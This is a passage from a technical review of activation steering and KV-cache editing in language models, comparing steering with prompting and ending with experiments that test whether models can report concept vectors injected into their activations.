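| Constant vectors trained on activations, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR trained on activations | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token improved results by 9 to 25 points when the edit covered one layer. But when it covered all layers, constant vectors did almost as well, and slightly better on the smallest model. So for personas, training and the number of layers account for most of the gap between steering with the difference in means and prompting.

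A comparison of activations suggests why constant vectors can work. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's edit was from the prompt's edit, on a scale where no steering scores 1. Single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they acted, so they were further from the prompted state than the unsteered model was. Some layers later they scored below 1. The later layers had apparently turned an unusual edit into one more like a prompt's, and the edit from a constant vector had begun to vary between tokens, as a prompt's edit does.

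From layer 10 onwards, A-PSR's activations were closer to the prompted activations than those from a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Measured by distance, at least, this trained edit was therefore no more unusual than a paraphrase, even though steered states have been proved almost surely to match no prompt exactly. Geometry may explain part of the result. The training data for each trait contained five wordings of the instruction. If the effects of such wordings scatter evenly around an average, an edit that reproduced that average would be only about 0.71 times as far from each wording as the wordings are from one another.

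PSR was less successful on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as writing a required number of sections. The table gives the percentage of format instructions that each model followed. "Text" and "activations" refer to the training objective.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
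| Constant vector, one layer (text) | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| S-PSR (text) | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| A-PSR (activations) | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| A-PSR (text) | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting plus S-PSR (text) | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

For several types of instruction, the error in the activations barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that moving the activations along one direction per layer cannot reproduce what the prompt does in these cases. Training on the text itself worked better in most settings, so an edit can produce much of the required behaviour without copying the prompt's internal states.

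Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because five of the twelve format types take an argument, and a module trained for "sections" has no information about whether the user wants two or three. Without those five types, A-PSR trained on text beat prompting on three of the four models.

The constant vector and S-PSR differ much more here than they do for personas. The constant vector, applied at one layer, hardly helped, while S-PSR, which varies the edit by token, raised accuracy to between 55% and 66%. One plausible reason is that a persona can affect every sentence, whereas a format often depends on getting a few particular tokens right. Combining a prompt with S-PSR reduced coherence somewhat but worked better than either alone on all four models, so the edit added something the prompt had not achieved.

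### Steering that stops after the first token

If a prompt acts strongly at only some tokens, steering may not need to act at every token. Zhu and Zhu tested the simplest way to steer fewer tokens, which is to stop early. Their method, Prefix Steering, covers one or five positions, starting at the final prompt token. On Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, they compared it with steering throughout the answer, prompting and no intervention.

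Three of Zhu and Zhu's five tasks concerned safety, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the last line of a maths solution to give the answer in a particular format, a LaTeX box in one task and plain text in the other. For these two, the steering vector was the average difference between final-token activations with and without the format instruction. This is an averaged version of the edit that Heyman and Vandeputte measured, taken at one token. To see whether steering impaired the model's other abilities, they also measured accuracy on the maths problems for the format tasks and on a test of general knowledge and reasoning for the other three.

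Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved accuracy better. On OLMo 3 7B, longer steering made the model only modestly safer and reduced accuracy more. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the final prompt token of a request for help with making a dangerous drug. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse with no further steering.

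Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already prefer to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them fits this habit and an instruction to answer plainly goes against it. If so, how much prompting benefits from instruction training depends on the request, because the same training may also have taught the model a habit that conflicts with a particular instruction.

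Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The available strengths for additive steering differed by factors of ten, so the best strength for full steering may have fallen between them. The safety task used only harmful requests, so it did not test whether the steered models also refused harmless ones. Zhu and Zhu also tested other ways of reducing the intervention on OLMo 3 7B, including gradually lowering its strength and two methods that adjust the strength at each token. Some gave stronger control than the short prefix in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

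The most surprising result is from the formatting tasks, where an edit at the very start still influenced the final line after the reasoning in between. The models had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem, and the judge counted a format only if it appeared in that final line.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

A program can also spread its edits over the answer by steering only some of the tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability $p$, regardless of what the token was. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Making the text more fearful or sad required steering a larger share, and steering 70% of tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. They measured fluency on Gemma 2 2B, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share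 of steered tokens rose.

They also tried steering the first 32 or 64 tokens as a block, with one coin flip per answer deciding whether to steer it. At $p = 0.5$, steering random tokens produced roughly twice as much fear as the 32-token block condition, but half of the answers in that condition received no steering. Steering the block every time would have doubled its average effect and made it about as strong as steering a random half of all tokens. The result is therefore consistent with Zhu and Zhu's finding that early positions matter a great deal.

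The best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. Zhu and Zhu's analysis of attention outputs is consistent with this, since a single edit has to be stronger to replace edits at many positions.

Random choice ignores what the model is writing. In *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared ways of spending a fixed budget of steered tokens. Their simpler rule measures how far each activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. The other rule, CLABS, also takes recent history into account. If $e_t$ is the gap between the target and the current alignment at token $t$, it updates a running average of the gap and uses both to set the probability of steering:

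$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t,$$

with $p_t$ kept between 0 and 1. Suppose $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$, $\kappa_i = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$. A single token with a gap of 2, after a stretch with no gap, gets a steering probability of 52%. After ten such tokens in a row the probability is 94%. CLABS thus spends more of the budget on sustained drift than on one stray word.

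On both models and all three targets, these two rules changed behaviour more than any other choice of the same number of tokens. When only a few tokens were steered, their effect was two to three times that of choosing tokens at random. With equally few tokens, steering where the model was most uncertain about the next word did no better than random choice, and usually did worse. This fits the pattern of a prompt's edits only if being uncertain about the next word differs from facing a choice that matters for the trait. For example, a model may be unsure which of two adjectives to write when neither affects how toxic the sentence is.

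Steering about half of the tokens with CLABS gave 89% to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions. For toxicity reduction on Gemma, perplexity was 23.9 with this method, compared with 23.0 for unsteered text, 30.2 for steering a random half of the tokens and 41.2 for steering all of them. The rule without memory was almost as good on these measures, so most of the benefit comes from using the current activation. Both rules changed behaviour more than prompting did at all but the smallest budgets. But Eshraghi and colleagues describe the two models as base models, which usually means they had not yet been trained to follow instructions. If so, prompting had little of its usual advantage.

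### How the effect of a brief edit lasts

If an edit makes the model write "Sorry", that word becomes context for the next step, and most texts that begin this way continue as refusals. Suppose an unedited model starts with "Sorry" 5% of the time, and an edit at the last prompt token raises this to 90%. If 95% of answers with this opening become refusals, compared with 5% of other answers, the edit raises the refusal rate from 9.5% to 86%, even though it doesn't change how the model continues after a given first word.

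Without such a loop, the effect of a single edit might fade. Eshraghi and colleagues use a model of this kind to analyse the stability of CLABS, assuming that an edit raises the alignment of the next token by some amount $g$ and that a fraction $\phi$ of any deviation carries over from each token to the next. After $n$ further tokens, the remaining effect is $\phi^n g$. With $\phi = 0.9$, only 0.5% is left after 50 tokens. An edit that influences the last line of a long solution is inconsistent with this model unless $\phi$ is extremely close to one, so something else probably preserves its effect.

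That could be the generated words or a state stored in the cache, such as a representation of what kind of answer the model is giving. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't show which, because ordinary steering changes the words and the cache together.

A swap test would separate them by combining the words of one run with the cache of another:

| | Words from the unsteered answer | Words from the steered answer |
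|---|---|---|
| Cache without the edit | Ordinary answer | Effect of the words alone |
| Cache with the edit | Effect of the stored state alone | Ordinary brief steering |

To test the effect of the words alone, one would take the steered answer up to some point, recompute the entire cache from its text with the unedited model, and let that model continue. Deleting only the keys and values at the edited position isn't enough, because later positions have already attended to it and their cache entries contain information from it.

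To test the stored state alone, one would edit the final prompt token as before, feed in the words of the unsteered answer for a while instead of the model's own choices, and then let the model continue freely. If the steered format then appeared as often as in ordinary brief steering, the stored state would be sufficient. If it appeared only when the steered words were present, the effect would be coming from the text. It might also be that neither is enough alone.

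The format of a final answer that follows reasoning would suit this test well, because the reasoning can be the same whether or not the answer is boxed. One could replace everything before the last line and check only the format. Refusals are less suitable, because once an answer has opened with "Sorry", the rest is mostly determined. Zhu and Zhu do not report a test of this kind.

For prompts, Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction comes close to one half of the swap. They removed the instruction but kept the words of the prompted answer, and the activations changed considerably at some tokens. An instruction therefore keeps affecting the activations through its stored keys and values, even after the answer has taken on the requested character. But they compared only activations and did not test how the model would have continued without the instruction, so the words alone might have been enough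 to sustain the behaviour.

### Self-correction under steering

The generated words can also counteract an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five chat models towards concepts unrelated to the question, at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability. The steering was still active during this second attempt, which also included an irrelevant law of optics.

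Such recoveries are rare. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength for each concept so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The count leaves out any return to the topic that the model doesn't put into words. Recoveries were most common at strengths slightly below the usual setting, where the model drifted off the topic but could still write coherently.

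An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of restarts in the largest model from 7.4% to 31.7%, with a similar success rate. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 autoencoder features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and those that did not. Setting these features to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not lower it. They do not claim that the features detect lost topics, since some look more like features for text structure.

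A model could notice its mistake by detecting the added vector or by reading its own off-topic words. To test whether the words alone are enough, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already begun off topic. The model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. The off-topic words alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering seems to make one less likely.

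How the steered model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The on-topic words it has just written should help it do so. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the model an on-topic opening of the same length, under the same steering, and letting it continue. Measured against steering with no supplied opening, text after a natural correction improved 2.1 times as much as text after the supplied opening. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain roughly half of the improvement after a natural correction.

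The other half could come from a stored internal state that the correction has changed, but the words may still account for some of it. Before a natural correction, the context contains a failed attempt and an admission of the mistake, which give the model more reason to avoid the steered concept than a supplied opening without them. Corrections may also happen more often in runs where the vector affects the model less. Ruling out these possibilities would require keeping the full text of a natural correction, recomputing its cache without the edit, and then resuming steering. If the model then drifted off topic more often than in the original run, the stored state would have to be the cause.

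## Editing stored keys and values instead of hidden states

A prompt affects some later tokens much more than others, because each token's query determines how much attention the prompt gets. Several groups have tried to get this selectivity without a visible prompt by editing the KV cache. Later tokens then receive the control signal through the same attention computation they use for ordinary text.

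### Learned entries

Learned keys and values go back to *Prefix-Tuning*, in which Li and Liang trained a few key-value pairs for every layer of GPT-2 and placed them before the input as "virtual tokens" that don't correspond to actual words.

One task was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with reference texts and are for each variant at its best tested length.

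| What training adjusts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Keys and values at all layers, before the input | 69.7 |
| Keys and values at all layers, between input and output | 67.9 |
| Soft tokens at the embedding layer only | 62.2 |
| Adapters with as many trained numbers as the prefix | 66.3 |
| Adapters with about 30 times as many | 68.9 |
| All weights of the model | 68.2 |

The gap between the first and third rows shows how much is lost when training can't choose the keys and values of each layer separately. With soft tokens, the model computes those of the upper layers from the embeddings. The position of the trained entries matters less. Li and Liang think that entries before the input work better because they also change how the model represents the input.

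The comparison with adapters was an early test of controlling a model through attention. At equal size, the prefix beat adapters by an average of 4.1 BLEU over three datasets. Li and Liang attribute this to the prefix making fuller use of the pretrained model. But adapters are small networks rather than constant vectors, and larger adapters scored almost as well as the prefix. With little training data, a prefix initialized with the activations of real words did much better than one initialized with random numbers.

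### Changing one stored position

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues introduced cache steering in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. The method needs no training, and they used it to make small models reason step by step before answering.

The method starts with pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples followed by the same new question. In one prompt the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers. The model processes both prompts, and the program records the keys and values of the last token at every layer. Averaging the differences between the two prompts over a few hundred pairs gives a key vector $S^k_\ell$ and a value vector $S^v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.

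To steer, the program lets the model process a new prompt as usual and then changes the stored entries of one token:

$$k_\ell' = k_\ell + c_k S^k_\ell, \qquad v_\ell' = v_\ell + c_v S^v_\ell .$$

The edit works best at the last token of the prompt, which matches the position the vectors came from. But by the time this token's keys and values are in the cache, the model has already predicted the first word of the answer. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the model attends to the edited entries while processing that token, before it generates any of the answer.

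The key coefficient $c_k$ is zero in nearly all of the final settings for cache steering, so in practice the method changes what attention copies from the chosen token without directly changing how much attention the token gets.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing stored keys and values avoids the amplification that makes ordinary steering unstable. An edit to a hidden state passes through every later layer, and repeated edits add up, whereas stored entries stay as they are. But the effects can still accumulate in later tokens that attend to those entries. An altered value from one layer can change a token's query in the next, where the token attends to another altered value.

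The experiments tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on science questions (ARC-Challenge), school maths (GSM8K), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and physical common sense (PIQA). The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | No intervention | "Let's think step by step" | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
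| GSM8K | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| PIQA | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but by only about one percentage point on average. It beat the short prompt in 13. These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. When the models sampled their answers instead, cache steering did better than no intervention in only 14 of the 24 cases. The gains on Llama-3.1-70B were larger. Cache steering raised its accuracy on a set of hard maths problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. That experiment did not include activation steering.

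Editing one position in the cache could change the length and style of a whole answer, but its effect on accuracy was much less clear. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens per answer with cache steering, compared with 156 without it and 175 with the prompt. The exception was GSM8K, where the models already reasoned at length. Vectors made from reasoning in a particular style also transferred that style. The smallest model used numbered steps in 95% of answers and analogies in 90%, although two rarer formats appeared in only 35% and 15%.

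The comparison with activation steering doesn't show why cache steering did better. The baseline, Contrastive Activation Addition, edited a single middle layer at every new token, while cache steering edited all layers once. The search for good settings also differed, because for cache steering it included the number of prompt pairs and the number of solved examples in each. In Heyman and Vandeputte's persona experiments, steering all layers instead of one made a large difference without editing the cache, so layer coverage alone might explain a gain of one point. The speed advantage is clearer, since cache steering added almost nothing to the normal 10 milliseconds per token, while activation steering raised that to about 15.

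Other methods of this kind edit different positions. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a general form that modifies keys or values, each with its own scaling factor, and lets the user mark which prompt tokens are the instruction.

### Whole texts as stored entries

A program can also store the complete cache of a text and load it later in place of the text, because the entries do not depend on what follows the text. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) stored background facts this way for questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions often require combining two passages. The stored cache gave the same answers as the visible text on all 700 questions, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's accuracy was 65.2% with the facts in either form and 28.4% without them.

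This is prompting with the computation done in advance, so it is a good reference point. But the entries must come from the right text. When Pustovit left out the formatting tokens that mark a system message, accuracy on Qwen fell to 59.2%.

Joining two separately computed caches is harder because of position encoding. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the attention score of a query at $t$ and a key at $j$ depends on

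$$(R_t\, q)\cdot(R_j\, k) = q \cdot (R_{j-t}\, k),$$

so only the distance between the two positions matters. Values are not rotated.

Suppose pack A has 100 tokens, pack B has 80, and the question starts right after them, at position 180. The first token of B should be at position 100, which is 80 tokens before the question. If the program computed B alone, that token's key has the rotation for position 0, so the model computes attention from the question as if the token were 180 tokens away. The first 80 positions also each have two tokens, one from A and one from B.

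Caches joined in this naive way gave 78.0% accuracy on 200 questions that required two facts. When the model processed B with A's cache already loaded, so that B's positions continued from the end of A, accuracy was 84.5%. A single pass over both texts gave 84.0%, one question fewer. Pustovit attributes the loss to broken positions, but loading A's cache first also lets B's tokens attend to A, which could help when a question depends on both. Computing B alone and rotating its keys by another 100 positions before joining could separate the two explanations, because the distances would be right but B would still contain no information from A.

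### Text-derived entries at selected layers

Liu and colleagues' method, Memory Inception, steers a model with stored keys and values computed from a text, such as a description of a personality or a list of hints for physics problems. The model processes the text once, separately from the conversation. At a few chosen layers, the model's own matrices convert the resulting activations into keys and values. These form a memory bank that only some attention heads can read, and they add no tokens to the conversation.

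An automatic selector chooses the heads. It needs a target bank for the desired trait and, where available, a reference bank for its opposite. For each head, it compares the best match between the query and the target keys $k^+$ with the best match among the reference keys $k^-$:

$$a = \max_j \frac{q \cdot k_j^+}{\sqrt d} - \max_j \frac{q \cdot k_j^-}{\sqrt d}.$$

A head whose best scores are 5 for the target and 2 for the reference gets a margin of 3. The selector averages each head's margins over calibration prompts and keeps the best heads in each layer. It then ranks the layers by their best heads and keeps the top few layers. This selection stays fixed for all tests.

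At a selected head, the output is a mixture of the prompt's output and those of the banks, much like the mixture for an added prompt token. With $o_b$ for the output from bank $b$ alone, and $b = 0$ for the prompt,

$$o = \sum_b \pi_b\, o_b, \qquad \pi = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \beta_b = \log\Big(\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{m=1}^{M_b} e^{s_{b,m}}\Big) + c_b .$$

Here $s_{b,m}$ is the attention score of entry $m$, $M_b$ is the number of entries and $c_b$ is an adjustable gain. When there is a reference bank, the gain raises the target's weight and lowers the reference's, by amounts that depend on which one the query matches better.

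The factor $1/M_b$ is a substantial change from ordinary attention. If all scores are equal, ordinary attention gives a bank of 10 entries 0.1% of the weight beside a conversation of 9,990 tokens. With the size correction and no extra gain, the bank gets 50%, however long the conversation is. A long context therefore doesn't weaken the bank as it weakens a prefix, but the heads also attend to the bank far more than they would to the same words in a prompt. In two examples that Liu and colleagues report, the selected heads gave 91% of their attention to the target bank.

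Rotary positions need special treatment because a bank has no position in the conversation. Liu and colleagues store its keys without rotation and compare them with the unrotated query, so the score is $q \cdot k$ regardless of the conversation's length. In effect, every entry is at distance zero from every token that attends to it. This prevents the distance errors of naive joining, but text can't produce this configuration, because a token in text is at distance zero only from itself.

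The results on the three tests are mixed. In the questionnaire test, each model rated itself on 50 personality statements, and the score was the change in the target trait minus the average change in the other four. In the free-text test, a judge model rated the traits in written replies. The dialogue test measured how far the model moved from an old style to a new one when the user asked for a change midway.

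| Test | Model | Prompting | Contrastive Activation Addition | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Questionnaire | Qwen3 30B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Free text | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Free text | Qwen3 30B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |
| Dialogue | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| Dialogue | Qwen3 30B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |

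Memory Inception leads on the Llama questionnaire because it has smaller side effects. Prompting moved the target trait slightly further, by an average of 1.10 points compared with 0.98, but it changed the other traits more than twice as much. The gap between the methods was much larger on some target traits. For example, prompting raised extraversion by 1.9 points and Memory Inception by only 0.2.

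The dialogue result for Qwen needs more caution. The prompting baseline kept its original instruction throughout, while Memory Inception could switch to a new bank. Liu and colleagues also publish scores for each pair of styles and each conversation length, and a simple average of these is 0.75 for Memory Inception, 0.81 for Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.84 for a prompt that the program replaced when the style changed. Unequal numbers of valid cases may explain why this order differs from the reported totals, but Memory Inception's lead in those totals evidently depends on the weighting. In the longest conversations that moved from a dismissive to an anxious style, the judge also rated the quality of Memory Inception's replies at 3.98 out of 10, compared with 7.42 for Contrastive Activation Addition and 8.52 for the original prompt.

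On physics problems, Qwen scored 76.9% with banks of general hints, 75.4% with the same hints in the prompt and 73.9% without hints. On applied maths, the prompt did better than the bank, with 67.3% against 63.8%, and Qwen scored 60.8% without hints. These tests left out activation addition because a page of hints doesn't fit naturally into a single vector.

Two details limit what the Qwen results show about attention. First, the implementation replaces the prompt's real evidence with one artificial score for speed, so the query-based selection between prompt and bank is only approximate. Second, the effect of layer selection is unsettled. Liu and colleagues report that agreeableness responded to a bank at a single layer, while the neuroticism score stayed negative with fewer than ten layers, but they say they have not yet fully tested how many layers to use or which ones.

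### Changing values and leaving keys alone

Pustovit also used stored caches to push a model towards text that the cache's own content did not call for. He wrote 30 pairs of code examples, one version with error handling and one without, and computed a cache for each. He then added the difference in values to a fresh cache and left its keys unchanged:

$$V' = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}), \qquad K' = K .$$

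When he also did the arithmetic on keys, only 27% of the outputs were still valid code at $\alpha = 1$. His explanation is that adding keys rotated for different positions doesn't produce a meaningful key. This is plausible, and might also explain why Belitsky and colleagues' search for good settings almost always ended with a key coefficient of zero. But attention is also more sensitive to changes in keys, because they alter the scores, and attention weights depend exponentially on scores, while a change in a value has only a proportional effect. Repeating the arithmetic on keys stored without rotation, as in Memory Inception, would show which reason matters more.

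Key edits can also have no effect, because adding the same vector to all of a head's keys cancels in the softmax. *DISCO* (2025) proves this for a method that adds separate difference-in-means vectors to queries, keys and values.

The value edit made both models write more defensive code. The average defensiveness score over 15 programming tasks, on a scale from 0 to 9, rose from 0.60 to 1.93 for Qwen and from 1.47 to 2.47 for Llama at the best strengths. Putting the examples in the prompt as text gave scores of 3.67 and 3.80, so the value edit produced 43% of the improvement that text did in each model. Qwen's output degraded quickly beyond the best strength, and at $\alpha = 3$ only 20% of its outputs were valid code.

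Restricting the edit to the middle third of the layers gave a score of 1.93 for Qwen, the same as editing all layers, and 2.27 for Llama. Editing only the last third had almost no effect. The middle layers presumably matter because later layers can still process what is read there. Cheng and colleagues found that the refusal vector worked largely through values, and Pustovit's result shows that changing stored values is enough to shift behaviour, without editing any hidden state. The layer results are less exact than the matching Qwen scores suggest, because the same kind of edit at the same strength scored only 1.27 for Qwen in another of Pustovit's tests.

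He then combined the two uses of the cache, loading facts for HotpotQA questions and editing the stored values to make the style more formal. Up to an edit strength of $\alpha = 0.7$, accuracy stayed at about 73% while the formality score rose from 0.20 to 0.24. At $\alpha = 2$, accuracy fell to 40.5%. Putting both the facts and the style instruction in the prompt gave 77.5% accuracy and a formality score of 0.26, both higher than the edit achieved at any strength that preserved accuracy.

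### Separating the route from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reading a signal through attention. On Llama, the activation baseline for Memory Inception added one vector at layer 14. Memory Inception supplied several hundred keys and values, computed from a written description, to selected heads at several layers. Any of these differences could account for a better score. As Luo and colleagues noted, an edit to the residual stream also changes keys and values, so the baseline uses attention too.

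A matched experiment would keep the content, layers, heads and average strength the same and vary only the link between the query and the amount delivered. Let $u$ be a change to the stored value at one position, and let $p_t$ be the share of attention that token $t$ gives to that position in a particular head. One could compare three additions to the head's output:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{cache}} = p_t\, W_O u, \qquad \Delta_t^{\text{constant}} = \bar p\, W_O u, \qquad \Delta_t^{\text{shuffled}} = p_{\pi(t)}\, W_O u .$$

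The cache condition is ordinary value steering. The constant condition gives every token the average share $\bar p$. The shuffled condition uses the same shares in a random order $\pi$, so the strength still varies but no longer depends on the query. If three tokens have shares of 0.4, 0 and 0.2, they each receive 0.2 in the constant condition and perhaps 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the shuffled one.

Each condition should have the same budget for tuning its strength, and researchers should compare side effects at equal levels of the trait. If the cache condition beat the shuffled one, the queries' selection would be the cause, since nothing else differs. If the cache and shuffled conditions performed equally well and both beat the constant one, uneven delivery would be enough to explain their advantage. If all three performed alike, the advantage of the published methods would have to come from their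 content, capacity or choice of layers. The same design would work for Memory Inception. Researchers would record how the bank changes each selected head's output at every token, then add the average or shuffled changes in place of the bank.

The outcome may depend on the behaviour. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, varying the strength by token helped much more with format instructions than with personas. They set the strength with a trained probe rather than with attention, but their result suggests that the three conditions would differ little for a trait such as flattery and a lot for a required number of sections.

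## Asking a model to report a vector that was added to it

In the experiments so far, researchers judged an edit by the text that followed it, such as flattery, refusals or answers in German. Researchers can also ask the model whether anyone has edited it. In one trial, a program added a vector for "ocean" to a Claude model's activations while the model answered this question. The model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

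The vector affected the text, but the model's report about it was wrong. To make a model write about the ocean, a vector only has to influence the output the way any steering vector does. For the model to correctly answer "yes" when asked whether its activations were edited, there must also be a path through which the presence of an edit changes its answer to that question.

### Accurate reports without self-monitoring

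Suppose a program adds a vector for "love" to a model's activations while someone asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and the vector then makes "love" the most probable next word. The answer is accurate, but the vector might also have led the model to complete "My favourite word is" with "love". The model can therefore give an accurate answer without representing the fact that its state concerns love.

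Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, called the general problem "causal bypassing". An intervention changes an internal state and also produces an accurate report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. Fine-tuning could do this. If researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as risk-seeking, the description may depend on the tendency, or the model may have learned the two separately from the training data.

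Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that effectively rules this out, in which researchers add a concept vector and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. A vector for "bread" can make the word "bread" more probable but has no obvious connection to the idea of being edited. If the vector makes the model answer "yes", the model has probably computed something from the edit besides its topic.

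### Concept injection in Claude models

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt introduces an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so in half the trials. The model's reply is "Ok". The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

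To make the vectors, Lindsey chose 50 words at random. For each word, he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from the line break before the question to the end of the answer.

A second model judged the answers, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. Requiring the yes first excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the edit from its own words, since a steered model often writes about the concept sooner or later. With a vector for "amphitheaters" added in a late layer, the model once denied any injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer to yes.

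Lindsey tested nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the network at a strength of 2 or 4. In 100 control trials without a vector, the production models never claimed to detect one. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

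The models therefore usually failed. When the vector was weak, they usually denied detecting a thought, and when it was strong, they talked about the concept instead of answering the question. A vector for "vegetables", for example, produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Some versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials, where no vector was added. The base models did so too and could not distinguish these trials from those with an added vector.

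A model might say yes only because doing so lets it use the word that the vector promotes. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it would name a concept whichever answer it gave. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Tests with other vectors first suggested that the content of the edit may matter little for detection. The negative of a concept vector has no obvious meaning, but at a strength of 4 it was about as effective as the original, and the words the model named followed no discernible pattern. Random vectors had to be much longer to work at all, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

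### A general push towards "yes"

Steering might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is normally no, and found no increase in yes answers. This control is weaker than it looks. If we ignore all words except "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends on the difference $\ell$ between their logits:

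$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is $-6$ for the question about injected thoughts and $-20$ for the question of whether humans can breathe underwater. The model says yes to the first question 0.25% of the time and practically never to the second. If steering adds 6 to both values of $\ell$, the probability of yes rises to 50% for the first question but stays below one in a million for the second. A general push toward yes could therefore look like detection while leaving the answers to control questions practically unchanged.

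*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Victor Godet's finding that steering Mistral-22B shifted its logits towards "yes" by a similar amount for the question about injected thoughts and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Godet later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, so a general push towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation.

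### An edit that only the cache contains

In Lindsey's main test, the vector is still active while the model answers, so it can affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They ran the model over a fixed opening exchange while adding a concept vector in layers 21 to 42, and stored the resulting keys and values. After removing the vector, they appended a fixed question about the injection and the words "The answer is", then recorded the probability that the next word was "yes".

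The model sampled no token while the vector was active, so the text was identical with and without the injection. Any difference in the answer had to come through the stored keys and values of the opening exchange. This corresponds to the condition in the swap test for brief steering that combines unsteered words with an edited cache, except that the outcome here is a report about the edit rather than a format or a trait.

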